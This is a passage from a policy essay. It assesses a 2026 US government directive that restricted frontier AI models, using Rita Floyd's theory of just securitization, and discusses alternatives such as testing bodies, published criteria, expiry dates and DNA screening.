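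A delay can be useful even if attackers eventually get the same ability. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) points out that Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and others used a private version of Mythos to find and fix flaws first, and suggests that a few weeks might have been enough. How much a delay achieves depends on how fast defenders can work. To use invented rates as an illustration, fixing 15% of the remaining flaws each month would leave 61% after three months and 27% after eight. Fixing only 2% a month, as might happen with old industrial equipment, would leave 85% after eight months. A delay long enough to protect a browser could therefore do little for a power station.

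A head start also requires defenders to have the model while attackers don't. Glasswing met this condition, but the June directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from both groups. The argument for delay therefore supports Anthropic's April decision better than the government's June directive.

### The June directive and just securitization

Rita Floyd, a security scholar, has developed a theory of when securitization is morally permissible, which she adapted partly from the just war tradition. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, lists five conditions for starting it:

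- A real threat exists to the survival or essential character of something, such as a society or a group of people.
- That thing is worth protecting because it meets basic human needs.
- The people calling for protection sincerely want to provide it.
- The expected good is greater than the expected harm.
- The measures have a reasonable chance of success, and a better one than less harmful alternatives.

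Her theory covers measures that most reasonable people would find unacceptable in normal times. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she separates these from "rhetorical" securitization, in which an audience accepts a claim about a threat but nobody changes their behavior. The June directive seems to go beyond rhetoric, because a cabinet secretary shut off a widely used product within hours, without an interagency review or any reasons in the letter.

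On the public evidence, the directive fails Floyd's first condition. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found was a real problem, but it didn't threaten the survival of the United States. Officials might have feared that a much wider breach of the safeguards was close, and classified evidence for that fear could change the verdict, because Floyd judges such decisions by the evidence available at the time. Officials published no such evidence, so the public can't apply her test properly.

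Nobody disputes that American society is worth protecting, but the evidence is mixed on whether the government intended the controls to protect it. The government was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, yet it lifted the controls once the company had fixed the reported problem. Commerce Secretary Lutnick also didn't identify in his letter what he was protecting, which makes his sincerity harder to judge.

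The license requirement is harder to defend as proportionate, because it restricted foreign defenders but not American criminals. The directive did succeed in one sense, since Anthropic trained a better filter. But Floyd asks whether a milder measure would have worked as well. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after officials asked it to, so a request to Anthropic might have been enough. If officials were right that Anthropic had already ignored a warning from Amazon, they had some reason to doubt that a request would work.

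Under Floyd's theory, meeting the other conditions can't justify a measure without a sufficiently serious threat. But the government may still have had reason to act even if its measure fails her test, because ordinary law can justify recalling an unsafe product that threatens nobody's survival. The problem in June was that no recall procedure existed for AI models.

The criminologist Ian Loader, writing in the same symposium, doubts that officials would use a test like this. He points out that people who securitize an issue often deny doing so. The Commerce Department, for example, could say that it only required an export license, as it routinely does. He also notes that such decisions happen in moments of excitement and anxiety, when few people will stop to consult a list of principles.

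Loader is also surprised that Floyd doesn't require public legitimacy. Kapoor and Narayanan partly address this omission with three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of government. The June directive had all three. The early model testing that Trump later made voluntary in his June 2 order shows these signs much less. Kapoor and Narayanan thought such testing could help defenders if agencies did it well.

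Floyd argues in *When Is Securitization Morally Required* that securitization can become a duty when it is the last resort. Suppose officials learned that a company would publish a model the next morning that could guide an amateur through making a contagious pathogen, and the company refused to wait. If no law allowed a quick recall, officials would probably have a duty under her theory to issue an emergency order. Governments can make such a last resort less likely by preparing ordinary powers in advance.

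### Ways to lower the cost

Leicht and Phillips-Robins, both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, similarly argue that officials overreact to a new danger when they haven't prepared another response. If nobody has tested open-weight models or agreed on standards for them, security agencies will find it easy to persuade political leaders that a ban is the only choice. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want CAISI, the government's civilian AI testing center, to start developing tests that assume attackers will remove a model's safeguards.

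The case for preparing early is strongest in biology. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks, but vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and outbreak detection systems take much longer. If officials waited until a dangerous model existed, they might have to delay its release for years to get the protection that a delay of a few weeks provided with Mythos.

Preparation could also backfire, because officials tend to use the tools they have. In June, they applied existing export-control law to a problem it didn't fit. A new office's powers therefore matter. An office that tests models and publishes its findings would give officials better information, while one that licenses releases would give them a veto. Leicht suggests an investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after an accident but doesn't regulate anyone.

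Leicht wants civilian agencies to keep a role in AI policy because Congress and the public can oversee them more easily than they can oversee intelligence agencies. But CAISI, a civilian body, stopped publishing reports on particular models in 2026, so this protection may be weak unless the law also requires publication. He puts more hope in outside evaluators. If private testing organizations become better than the NSA at examining models, intelligence officials can't argue that only they have the expertise. Outside evaluation would work best if the evaluators didn't depend on the companies for their fees and could publish their findings.

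Published criteria would make restrictions more predictable and could also make people safer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a company that discovered dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell the government if doing so could lead to an arbitrary ban. Officials would then lose time they needed to prepare. Publishing the criteria in advance and protecting whistleblowers would reduce this problem. Officials could still keep the details of particular attacks secret.

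Under Floyd's rules for ending securitization, officials should end exceptional measures as soon as the threat is gone, and ideally say so publicly. An expiry date could help enforce this. For example, an emergency order might lapse after 30 days unless officials published their reasons and persuaded a court or Congress to extend it. This wouldn't have shortened the June directive, which ended sooner, but it might have helped more with the White House's framework for testing models, which was still secret months after officials finished it.

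Expiry dates are only a partial solution, because legislators can renew a power without thinking hard about it. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with expiry dates on some of its surveillance powers, and made most of those powers permanent in 2006. Leicht uses the same act as a warning against legislating in a crisis. He would rather Congress pass a minimal law soon, preferably the FRONTIER Act, than wait for a better one, because executive power will keep growing in the meantime. That seems right if the law includes real limits on emergency orders. A hasty law without them might only confirm the powers officials already claim.

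Leicht advises supporters of open-weight models to fund research on removing dangerous abilities so thoroughly that nobody can train them back in. Narayanan and Kapoor list such "forgetting" techniques among the nonproliferation measures they dislike, since defenders may need the same abilities. This objection is stronger for hacking than for biology, because a hospital's security staff may need a model that finds software flaws, while few people need one that can design a contagious pathogen.

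Resilience also costs money. Kapoor and Narayanan argue, plausibly, that governments neglect it because testing the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power companies requires funding from Congress and cooperation among thousands of organizations, whereas the executive branch can restrict an AI company on its own. Ferren wants the government to pay for some of this work, because companies that sell shares to the public may stop subsidizing it.

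The two sides can still agree on some measures. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing defenders would be especially dangerous if AI is abnormal. Controls on synthetic DNA have even broader support. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make the DNA for everyone else, and Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening of orders. These controls restrict access to a physical material that attackers would need, whichever AI model they used.
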